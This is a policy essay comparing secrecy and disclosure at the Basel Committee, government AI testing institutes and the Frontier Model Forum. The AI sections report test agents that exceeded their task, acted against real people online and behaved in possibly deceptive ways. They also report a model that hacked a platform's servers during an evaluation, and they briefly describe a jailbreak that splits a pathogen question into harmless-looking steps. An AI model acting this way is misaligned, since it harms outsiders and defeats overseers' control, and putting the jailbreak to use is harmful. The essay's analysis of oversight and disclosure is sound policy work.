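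The new standards abolished banks' own models for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, errors and lawsuits. They restricted models for loans to large companies and financial institutions, and set minimum values for some of the estimates that banks could still make. They also introduced an "output floor":

$$\text{RWA} = \max\left(\text{RWA}_{\text{model}},\ 0.725 \times \text{RWA}_{\text{standard}}\right)$$

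Risk-weighted assets (RWA) are the denominator of the Basel I ratio. Suppose a bank has RWA of $100 billion by the standard method and $60 billion by its own models. It must now use $72.5 billion, so at 8 percent it needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4.8 billion.

The meetings stayed closed, so something else must explain the change, most likely the financial crisis, which discredited the models and weakened the banks' standing with regulators. The Committee had also admitted emerging economies by then.

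Large banks still won points of detail. After the Committee proposed a new way to measure trading risk in 2013, American firms told the Fed that a different method would be less burdensome, because they already used something similar in stress tests. The Committee adopted that method. In 2015 a study of confidential bank data found that a draft standard formula would require almost nine times as much capital for trading risk as the banks' own models did, and the Committee adjusted the draft. The change may have corrected a badly designed formula or been a concession to banks whose models were too optimistic. Only people who signed the confidentiality agreement can examine each bank's figures to judge which it was.

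### Public grades without penalties

In 2012 the Committee began to check whether its members were doing what they had agreed to do. Each jurisdiction reports its progress, and the Committee publishes the results on a dashboard. Teams of experts from the Committee's members also compare each jurisdiction's rules with the standards, relying mostly on published laws. Where a national rule departs from the standard, the team uses confidential bank data to work out how much the difference matters. The team then proposes grades, a separate team reviews the draft, and the full Committee approves and publishes the report.

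The four grades are compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant and non-compliant. In December 2014 the Committee graded the American Basel III rules as largely compliant and the European Union's as materially non-compliant. Many of the Committee's members came from EU countries, so they were not simply doing each other favours. The United States was assessed five times between 2014 and 2023.

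This is the most open part of the Committee's work. Inspectors get confidential access, and their verdict is public. But the Committee cannot fine a country or overrule its laws, so a bad grade has consequences only if markets, lenders or other governments act on it. A country that has not written any national rules cannot be given a detailed assessment and is only listed as late on the dashboard.

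### The American retreat from Basel III

American regulators helped write the 2017 and 2019 standards and made limiting banks' use of their own models a priority. They did not propose rules to apply most of these standards in the United States until September 2023. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), the Fed estimated that its plan would raise the main capital requirement by 16 percent across the affected banks. A revised plan in 2024 would have raised it by an estimated 9 percent for the largest banks, but neither plan took effect.

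In March 2026 the regulators withdrew the 2023 plan and issued three new proposals (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new version would cut capital requirements by about 5 percent, according to CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), a Chinese financial news report that calls it a major victory for the banks. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) notes that it set no deadline for banks to comply. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the Fed to approve final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026).

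The three estimates cover different groups of banks, but they clearly move from an increase to a cut. This shows how little the agreement constrained one of the Committee's most powerful members, the United States, which had still not put the 2017 deal into force nine years later. The cut doesn't prove that the new rules fall short of the Basel standard, because American requirements were already stricter in places.

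The retreat also took place largely in public. American agencies must publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it, and the 2023 plan failed at that stage. Barr and Miller had defended the Basel process partly because national rule-making gives the public a say, while critics dismissed that rule-making as a rubber stamp. Michael Barr was the Fed's vice chair for supervision when it issued the 2023 plan, and the plan's failure supported his argument.

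Lall's theory also fits this episode, though not in the way he expected. He argued that early access matters most when a deal needs no domestic ratification, because groups that arrive later can't reverse it. In the United States, the later stage did matter, and the large banks benefited from it. Their opposition doesn't fully explain the outcome, because other groups also opposed the plan and new regulators took over in 2025.

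### Banks that complain of secrecy

Carney (2025), in *What happens in Basel doesn't stay there*, written for the American Bankers Association, objects that the Basel Committee often consults the public "after key decisions have already been made". He says American regulators then treat the agreement as settled, and farmers, small businesses and utilities may hear of it only when the national version is nearly finished. He wants regulators to publish the issues and possible solutions before they start to negotiate.

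The community banks made the same complaint about timing in 2001, but Carney overstates it. The Committee published 13 consultation papers on the standards of 2017 and 2019 and received about 750 letters, some of which led it to change its proposals. Its 2014 draft removed outside credit ratings from the standard approach to loans, and the next draft restored them after objections. But few people outside finance take part in these consultations, and only eight letters on the output floor came from the United States. Carney also has an interest, since the farmers and utilities he speaks up for had criticised a rule that would have cost his own members money.

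Large banks can also make their case in private meetings. The lawyers Bisanz and Taft note in *US Participation in the Basel Committee and the Issue of Transparency* that the Fed's and the OCC's meetings with banks do not seem to appear in the public file on the American rule. They concede that the agencies may not have had to include these meetings, because they took place before the proposal came out.

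Members of Congress proposed at least six measures for more disclosure in 2023 and 2024, and none became law. In March 2025 Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana introduced the Transparency in Banking Act. It would require the American members to report every year on who will attend Committee meetings, which problems and options they will discuss, and which standards might affect the United States. They would also have to tell Congress within 30 days about any significant change in the Committee's plans, with a summary of the minutes and the American positions and votes. The legislative tracker congress.wiki still showed no progress on the bill in June 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

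Early notice of the options would give outsiders the warning that community banks lacked in 2001. A list of votes would add little, because the Committee decides by consensus. Publishing American positions while talks continue is riskier. According to an analysis on congress.wiki, it could make negotiators less flexible and less candid. It would also expose the unfinished positions that officials most want to protect. Congress could avoid most of that risk by asking for the positions only once a standard is final. GAO has already described the American positions on the 2017 and 2019 standards in the version of its report that the agencies would not let it publish.

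## Government AI institutes and their international network

The government institutes that test frontier AI models before release have to ask labs for access, and a lab may refuse, whereas bank supervisors can order a bank to hand over its records. The institutes promise to keep much of what they see confidential, and when they do publish, they write about companies whose cooperation they will need to test the next model.

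### Two institutes that test by consent

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In a founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government said its purpose was to gather evidence on the risks of advanced AI so that progress would not surprise Britain or the world. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It advises ministers and does not regulate labs.

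AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes how the institute tests models. Testers ask whether a model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological or cyber attack, whether it can act alone in ways that limit human oversight, how it affects people and society, and how easily users can get round its safeguards. A first round of automated tests takes a week or two, including checks and a report. If the results are worrying, specialists spend another week or two probing the model by hand, and the most serious cases take several weeks. AISI does not certify models as safe because it considers the science too young.

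Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after their release, and it agreed to send them safety feedback. The British and American institutes had also agreed to work together, and had started testing models jointly by October 2024.

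### What is public about the terms

Testers need more access to a model than customers get. A released model refuses most requests for help with a weapon, so testing only that version shows how well the refusals work but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. AISI therefore asks labs for a "helpful only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse, and for the ability to turn off other safeguards. It also wants to talk to the staff who tested the model in-house and see their results.

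AISI also needs to keep its test questions secret from the labs, so it wants them to guarantee that they will not log what its testers type. A lab that could read the questions could train its model to handle them without fixing the underlying danger.

AISI's 2024 description covers some of the terms that matter for candour and leaves out others.

| Term | AISI's public description |
|---|---|
| Who inside the institute sees a lab's material | Staff on named lists, if they need to know; code names stand for each lab and each test |
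| When the lab hears the results | Before it releases the model |
| What the institute keeps from the lab | Its full test methods; in 2024 it was still working out how to tell a lab about findings that bear on national security |
| Who decides whether to publish | Not stated |
| Whether the lab can read or change the text first | Not stated |

The announcement of the American agreements likewise described access and feedback but gave no rule about publication.

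A lab that sees a draft report can correct mistakes in it, but it can also ask for gentler wording, and a reader of the final version can't tell which happened. AISI limits this problem through preregistration. Before it receives a model, its staff settle the methods, draft the report and write down what kinds of headline claims they expect to make. A lab that wanted a different framing would then be asking them to depart from a plan AISI had approved before anyone saw the results. Preregistration doesn't help if the institute keeps the whole report private.

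### A voluntary review with private rules

In 2026 the US government added a second way for officials to see models early. An executive order of 2 June promised a "voluntary process" in which labs would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. According to the news article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, the order ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime. Later that month, two weeks after an export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users. OpenAI executives pointed out that the voluntary framework did not yet exist.

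Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* called the reviews "nominally voluntary". OpenAI complied with the request, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to employees that the company had told the government "this is not our preferred long term model" (quoted in Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

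Officials finished the framework by its August deadline. It provides for tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and labs can choose whether to take part, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. On 4 August officials met technology leaders to settle the process. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the process would apply only to models that their developers tightly control, and that it was unclear whether or when the White House would publish the details. Even this scope became known only through participants who spoke anonymously because the meeting was private, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*.

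Detailed tests of hacking ability should stay secret because they are an information hazard and because a lab that knew them could prepare its model for them. But publishing the deadlines, the kinds of model covered and the consequences of refusing would not help attackers. While those terms stay unpublished, a lab has no text to cite when officials ask for more than they first agreed, and the public can't tell whether labs are being asked or ordered to take part.

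### Ten members and few obligations

The institutes also belong to an international network, which first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the members chose four priorities: research, testing, guidance and including more countries. Each is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". For example, members may share results from their domestic tests, but none has promised to.

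In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported the change from a draft document a day before the British government announced it. The government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, described the change as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The public record does not show which members wanted to remove the word "safety" or whether any objected. The British and American institutes had already dropped it from their own names.

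The network publishes its technical conclusions. Members have issued reports on joint testing exercises, which focused on methods, such as how to test a model in several languages. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, members agreed in San Diego that evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work, state their uncertainty, and write headline findings that a policymaker can follow. The same post also records disagreements, but attributes them only to "attendees". They could not agree, for instance, on how flexible a standard report template should be, and they left open how much evaluators should reveal about their tests.

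The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities, and keeping logs. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces it together with three papers that individual members signed. Singapore wrote about testing whole products rather than bare models, and France about what to test first when money and time are short. Canada wrote about disclosure, arguing for as much transparency as possible but allowing information to be withheld if publishing it might help someone misuse a model or put test questions into the training data of later models, which could then answer from memory.

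Neither of Canada's reasons would justify hiding which model a government tested or how badly it performed. Yet the network mentioned no lab or model in its two posts in 2026. It also hasn't published minutes, so readers can learn that attendees disagreed about templates but not what each of them wanted.

Secrecy matters less in the AI network than it did in the Basel Committee, where banks had billions at stake. The network writes voluntary advice about measurement, so a lab has much less to gain by capturing it. That could change if a legislature made the advice compulsory, and no one could then reconstruct how members had arrived at it.

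### The models withheld in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited set of American organisations without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic had announced that it was working with the US government to widen access. Asked about the omission, Britain's Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote of fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

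On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering the models launched that week.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official justified the request by saying that the companies were American and that Washington had treated every earlier frontier model the same way. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*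 (2026), a Reuters report, cites only two people for the story, that official and one other person familiar with the matter. A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and would again let labs give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report and included no immediate comment from President Trump's representatives or either lab.

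In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri (2026) argue that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. But Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without British testing more than three weeks before the first report, and the public does not know when the White House first made its request.

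The official's claim about a consistent policy is also hard to check. AISI tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, in the same week that OpenAI released it in early September. This timing fits the policy only if American officials had already finished with Astra, and they have not said whether they had.

Waiting for US officials could leave AISI too little time to test a model before its release. If the Americans used all of the executive order's 30 days, British testers would receive the model on the day it was released. They could still study it, but the lab would get any warning too late to act before customers had the model. AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks, so even if it had half of the 30 days, it could not finish some of them.

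Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so Anthropic could decline without penalty. Concern for its reputation did little to discourage it either, because outsiders did not know exactly what the company had promised AISI and couldn't tell whether it had broken its word. AISI depended on third parties as well as on the labs' goodwill, since a third party could ask the labs to stop cooperating and give its reasons in private.

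The reversal came soon after the request became public, so embarrassment may have caused it. British ministers may equally have won the point in private, or the administration may have been changing course anyway. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. It is unclear which explanation is right, because neither government has published its side of the exchange.

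Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain would need legislation to end its reliance on goodwill. A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would have less effect on a model that a lab offers only to American organisations, and it could not overrule an American export ban, such as the one that briefly cut foreign users off from Anthropic's top models in June.

### AISI's report on its own failure

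A month before it lost access to Mythos 5.1, AISI had to decide how much to disclose about a failure of its own. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. Some of the AI agents in the test had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it. AISI published its *Incident Report* and a full technical version on 4 August, the same day White House officials were discussing their own testing rules in the private meeting with technology leaders.

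The report included details unflattering to both the institute and the labs. AISI disclosed that it had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters to see what an attacker could do with them. It had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reported that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI and that the institute described some of their behaviour as "novel and potentially deceptive".

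AISI also made promises that readers could follow up. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and said that before resuming them it would tighten internet access, monitor tests as they ran, and reconsider how it designed them. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had done all three, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and was resuming most of its testing. It also listed the work that remained. The evidence for these changes is mostly AISI's own account, but a later failure of the same kind would show that they had not been enough.

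On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of why Claude Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to that model, which AISI had used in 43 runs. That is about one run in five, compared with one in 79 for the other models combined. Customers and rival labs can make this comparison only because both organisations named the model and published their counts. Anthropic also confirmed that AISI's cyber tests no longer included open internet access as standard.

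Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI four weeks after the incident report in which AISI named the labs, but the report does not seem to have been the reason. Anthropic tied the model's release to coordination with the US government, and the White House request that emerged later supports that explanation. OpenAI's models had also appeared in the report, and OpenAI still gave AISI its most advanced model in early September.

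### Does dependence soften the findings?

Defenders of confidentiality can point to the access AISI gets in exchange. Labs have let its testers work with safeguards switched off, as Anthropic confirms they did with Mythos 5. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. A lab would be reckless to give such a version of its model to testers who might leak it or publish a method for defeating its safeguards, so this work surely requires some confidentiality.

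That argument applies to the model, the methods of attack and the lab's trade secrets, but less easily to the results. No one has compared labs' cooperation with a discreet institute and a more outspoken one, so any estimate of how much cooperation an institute would lose by publishing more findings is a guess. The events of September also show that discretion does not guarantee access, since the White House's stated reasons did not involve any leak or indiscretion by AISI.

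The opposite worry is that an institute that needs access to a lab's next model will be lenient about its current one. The best evidence for this is AISI's choice of which models to name when it publishes results. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that, at one stage, AISI had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had reported on 22 models without naming them. In 1.8 million attempts to get round the safeguards of those 22, testers identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model proved vulnerable. Because the results were anonymous, they showed an industry-wide problem without giving customers a reason to leave any particular lab.

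AISI is more willing to name models that it can test without permission. Its summary of one study names two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but compares them with unnamed "frontier closed models". Anyone can download the open models, so their makers have no early access to withhold. The contrast fits the theory of dependence, though the study was about open models and would not have made sense without naming them.

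The wording of AISI's findings gives the theory less support. In its report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AISI disclosed that testers had defeated the safeguards in most cases using publicly available techniques. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, used the report to argue that the model combined dangerous abilities with weak protection. AISI had also noted that other systems showed similar weaknesses. A lab would welcome that statement, but it was also true and useful to readers. AISI was no more deferential in October 2026, when it named Mythos 5 in its published study of the model's misconduct. The Telegraph had reported twelve days earlier that AISI's access was safe.

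The incident is a special case because it had harmed or threatened outsiders, whom AISI could hardly have avoided informing, and it might have become public anyway. An ordinary test that goes badly for a lab has no victims to notify, and if AISI withholds the result, nobody outside will notice. Any softening would be hardest to detect in such cases, because critics can examine only the reports that AISI chose to publish.

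AISI could address much of this suspicion by adopting a general rule about publication. For example, it might list every model it tests before release and publish a summary of each result by name after a fixed delay, leaving out methods of attack. Prat's argument about timing would support a delay long enough for people to see how the model behaved in use. AISI would then no longer have to decide case by case whether to embarrass a company whose cooperation it needs. Some labs might refuse to submit models on those terms, which would give the first direct evidence of how much AISI's access depends on keeping results confidential.

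## The Frontier Model Forum and confidential sharing between labs

A trick that gets round one model's safeguards may well work on other companies' models. A lab that discovers such a trick can't publish the details without giving them to attackers, but if it keeps quiet, its rivals stay exposed. The Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel for labs to warn each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and by June 2026 Amazon and Meta were also members.

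The Forum's executive director calls it an "industry-supported non-profit" in the *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), prepared for a House subcommittee. It has the US tax status of a business association and a policy against lobbying. It passes information between members, funds research and writes guidance on safety practices. It does not set binding rules, though three of its members hope to launch a separate standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

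### The agreement of March 2025

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working out the scope with the firms' experts and lawyers, and had also tried out briefings on work that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), the Forum helped alert researchers at the other firms.

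The agreement covers three categories of information. Each kind of report also gives something away about the firm that sends it.

| Category | Example | What rivals learn about the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | A jailbreak that works on the sender's model | Its safeguards can fail |
| Threats | The methods of a group trying to break into a lab's systems | Somebody is attacking it |
| Capabilities of concern | Evidence that a model could help to make a biological weapon | How far its newest model has got |

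A firm that reports a threat is usually the victim, so it has little to be embarrassed about. Reporting a dangerous capability in its own model is harder, particularly if the model is unreleased and rivals want to know what it can do.

Suppose a tester at one lab finds that breaking a question about a pathogen into harmless-looking steps gets a full answer from the lab's model. The Forum has not published its procedure, but what it has published suggests a route like this:

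1. The lab decides whether to share the finding. Its lawyers check that it fits one of the three categories and contains nothing that competitors should not discuss, such as prices.
2. The lab sends the finding to the other members through the Forum's confidential system.
3. Security staff at the other five firms try the trick on their own models.
4. A firm whose model also fails can use the finding to strengthen its filters, write new tests or create training data that teaches the model to refuse.

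These uses are among nine that the agreement permits, according to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. All nine relate to safety and security, and they do not include advertising a rival's weakness. The Forum has not disclosed whether a firm that receives a warning must fix the flaw, or even tell the sender whether the trick worked.

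A lab that finds a flaw gains little directly when its rivals repair their models, but it may still share the finding because it wants their warnings in return, or because a disaster at one lab would damage the whole industry. The Forum has only six members, so a firm that never contributes will stand out. If a firm reports minor findings but holds back a serious one, the others won't notice unless one of them later finds the same flaw and asks questions. It is therefore easier for members to punish a firm for never reporting than for hiding a serious finding.

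### What the Forum discloses

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had "successfully shared" information of all three kinds. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions on subjects such as biology or hacking that have both legitimate and harmful uses. Its May brief said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but did not describe any of them.

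The full agreement is not public, and neither is the number of reports, how long firms took to send them, whether any firm refused to share, or whether there is a penalty for staying silent. The Forum's claim of success would be true whether members had exchanged hundreds of urgent warnings or a few old jailbreaks.

Some of this secrecy is justified. Publishing a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers, and the Forum plans to share some tools only with selected outsiders because they are too sensitive to publish. But an attacker would learn nothing useful from the number of reports in each category last year, or from the typical delay between finding a flaw and reporting it. The Basel Committee publishes grades for its members' rules while protecting the bank data behind them. The Forum could similarly publish totals, which would not single out any firm.

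The private channel also does little to inform people outside it. The Forum publishes general research on capabilities and risks, and many labs have their own voluntary arrangements with government testers. Even so, Meserole told Congress that policymakers had known relatively little about where models' hacking abilities were heading. By his account, the labs could see the long-term trends, and the newest models' abilities were in line with them and "should not have come as a surprise".

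### Sharing with rivals and reporting to the authorities

The May brief tries to distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and voluntary, and information goes in several directions. An incident report goes one way, to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law requires it. The brief treats incident response, the work of containing the damage, as a third activity.

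In July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Such an event should clearly be reported to the authorities. If another lab's model had tried something similar a month earlier and failed, the near miss would probably have gone through the voluntary channel under the Frontier Model Forum's scheme. Other labs could have learned from it, but regulators and the public might never have heard of it.

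The brief warns that if taking part in the channel creates a legal duty to report, firms "will rationally limit what they share". This applies the argument for confidential committee deliberation to companies. It is plausible, since a firm that expected a fine for every admission would certainly tell its rivals less. But the Forum offers no figures on how much less, and keeping the channel separate from legal reporting, as it recommends, could also let firms share awkward events there instead of reporting them.

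The definition of an incident therefore matters, and the Forum wants the firms that must report to help write it. These firms know the technology best, but they also benefit from a high threshold for reporting. A legislature could meet the Forum's main concern by making the duty to report depend only on what happened. A lab would then have to report a serious incident whether or not it had told its rivals, so telling them would create no extra duty.

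### Sharing information about copied models

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three labs were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. The practice is common and often harmless, but the labs object when competitors do it on a large scale, in breach of the labs' terms of service.

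Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's office's summary of a bill on cooperation between labs. That is under 700 exchanges per account on average, so a single account could easily pass for a busy customer. Labs could more easily spot someone copying several of their models at once if they shared information such as the network addresses behind suspicious accounts or "hashed" prompts. Hashed prompts are scrambled fingerprints that show whether two labs received the same question without revealing it.

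It is unclear how far this cooperation went. In June, Meserole told the subcommittee that the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). His account is compatible with that of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, who described cooperation on detection, but it suggests that the cooperation was more tentative.

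Stopping the copying matters for safety because a distilled model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. If its developer lets anyone download it, nobody can monitor its use. Meserole testified that foreign models had once trailed American ones by 12 to 18 months and now trailed by four to six, and he thought distillation had contributed. A shorter lead gives hospitals and water companies less time to repair their systems before attackers have similar tools.

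The labs also have money at stake. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people largely accept distillation by researchers who are not trying to compete commercially with the lab whose model they use. By that standard, whether distillation is acceptable depends on competition rather than danger. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, testified at the June hearing that American businesses use Chinese models because they are the best-performing models that anyone can download and adapt. These businesses have no seat in the Forum, and an effective campaign against copying could leave them with worse or more expensive models.

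The campaign therefore serves both safety and the labs' commercial interests. A shared list of fraudulent accounts helps a lab block people copying its model's knowledge of viruses just as well as people copying its skill at writing advertisements. The labs could show that safety came first by concentrating on accounts that extract dangerous abilities, but outsiders could check this only if they knew what the labs share.

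Even if the motive were purely safety, the episode would be weak evidence of candour, because the labs were reporting what others had done to them and all of them gained from stopping it. Warning rivals about a failure of its own would be a harder test of a lab's candour, but the public record contains no specific example of a member using the Forum to do that before making the failure public.

### Why competition law makes labs cautious

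American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because companies can use private talks with rivals to raise prices or hold back products. Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Telling a rival about a jailbreak does not look much like price fixing. A joint promise to delay a dangerous model carries more antitrust risk, because companies that agree to hold back a product are restricting output, which courts may treat as illegal in itself. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that public safety arguments do not fare well even under the rule of reason.

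The essay describes how uncertainty about antitrust law discourages cooperation between labs. An engineer who finds a flaw needs a lawyer's permission to contact a counterpart at another lab, and whether the contact is legal depends on the details of each case. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A firm can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. Reassurance from the agencies would not stop private plaintiffs from suing or protect a firm from claims under state law.

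Companies had similar worries about sharing information on cyberattacks. The two agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing, and Congress passed an exemption the following year. The exemption may not have changed much about what was legal, but it gave companies' lawyers a clear text to rely on. It covers traditional cybersecurity but not the newer risks from AI models.

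The Just Security contributors drafted their own legislative proposal and advised the current bill's sponsors, so they have a stake in the claim that legal concerns limit cooperation between labs. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit it. A lab that doesn't want to help its competitors can use legal concerns as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell whether those concerns are genuine.

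### What the Schiff–Banks bill would exempt

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced a bill to reduce this uncertainty, and two representatives sponsored it in the House. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two activities from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or help about certain AI risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, training, testing or use of AI in order to reduce those risks. The bill lists six:

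- theft, distillation or military use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the risks above;
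- weak security that could lead to one of these risks, or that lets one of the four countries gain access.

The second exemption goes well beyond sharing warnings. Under it, several labs could lawfully agree to postpone training a new model, but readers would not learn this from Schiff's summary or from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Schiff's summary lists only sharing threat information and assistance as things companies may do, and refers to delays only as "any coordinated action". Banks's office describes a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" for sharing threat information and coordinating "defensive measures".

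If companies are sued, the bill requires them to prove that they acted in good faith and that their "exclusive purpose" was to reduce a listed risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other aim. A firm that receives information must have controls to limit other uses of it. Before agreeing on a delay, the companies must notify the Justice Department in writing, though they need not wait for its approval. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their case, or if the plan would probably increase the listed risks overall.

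The exclusive-purpose test could hinder the cooperation the sponsors most want. Blocking a Chinese competitor from copying a model protects both national security and revenue. A court would have to decide whether the commercial motive was insubstantial, and the labs would bear the burden of proof. Cautious lawyers might therefore keep advising against such cooperation.

The safeguards also have a gap. Under the bill, the exemption for sharing information and assistance explicitly does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but there is no such statement for agreements to delay or limit AI. The other conditions would rule out an ordinary price-fixing deal. An agreement to keep a model from certain customers would be harder to classify, because it might be a sensible precaution, a boycott, or both.

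The public would not see the notices to the Justice Department. The bill exempts them from freedom-of-information requests, orders officials to withhold them "without discretion", and sets no date for making them public. If the labs secretly agreed to hold back a model for six months, customers and smaller developers might never learn there was an agreement to challenge. Some of what the notice says about the specific risk could be dangerous to publish, but it would usually be safe to publish the companies' names and the length of the delay.

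### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not reveal how they had found them. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The government had referred to the discoveries in public on 2 December.

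The labs did not name any algorithm, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did tell people to move faster to the newer "post-quantum" encryption standards, which rely on different mathematics and do not have the same weaknesses.

| Item | What the labs did | Would publication help an attacker? | Why outsiders might want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of attack | Withheld it | Yes, directly | To check the result |
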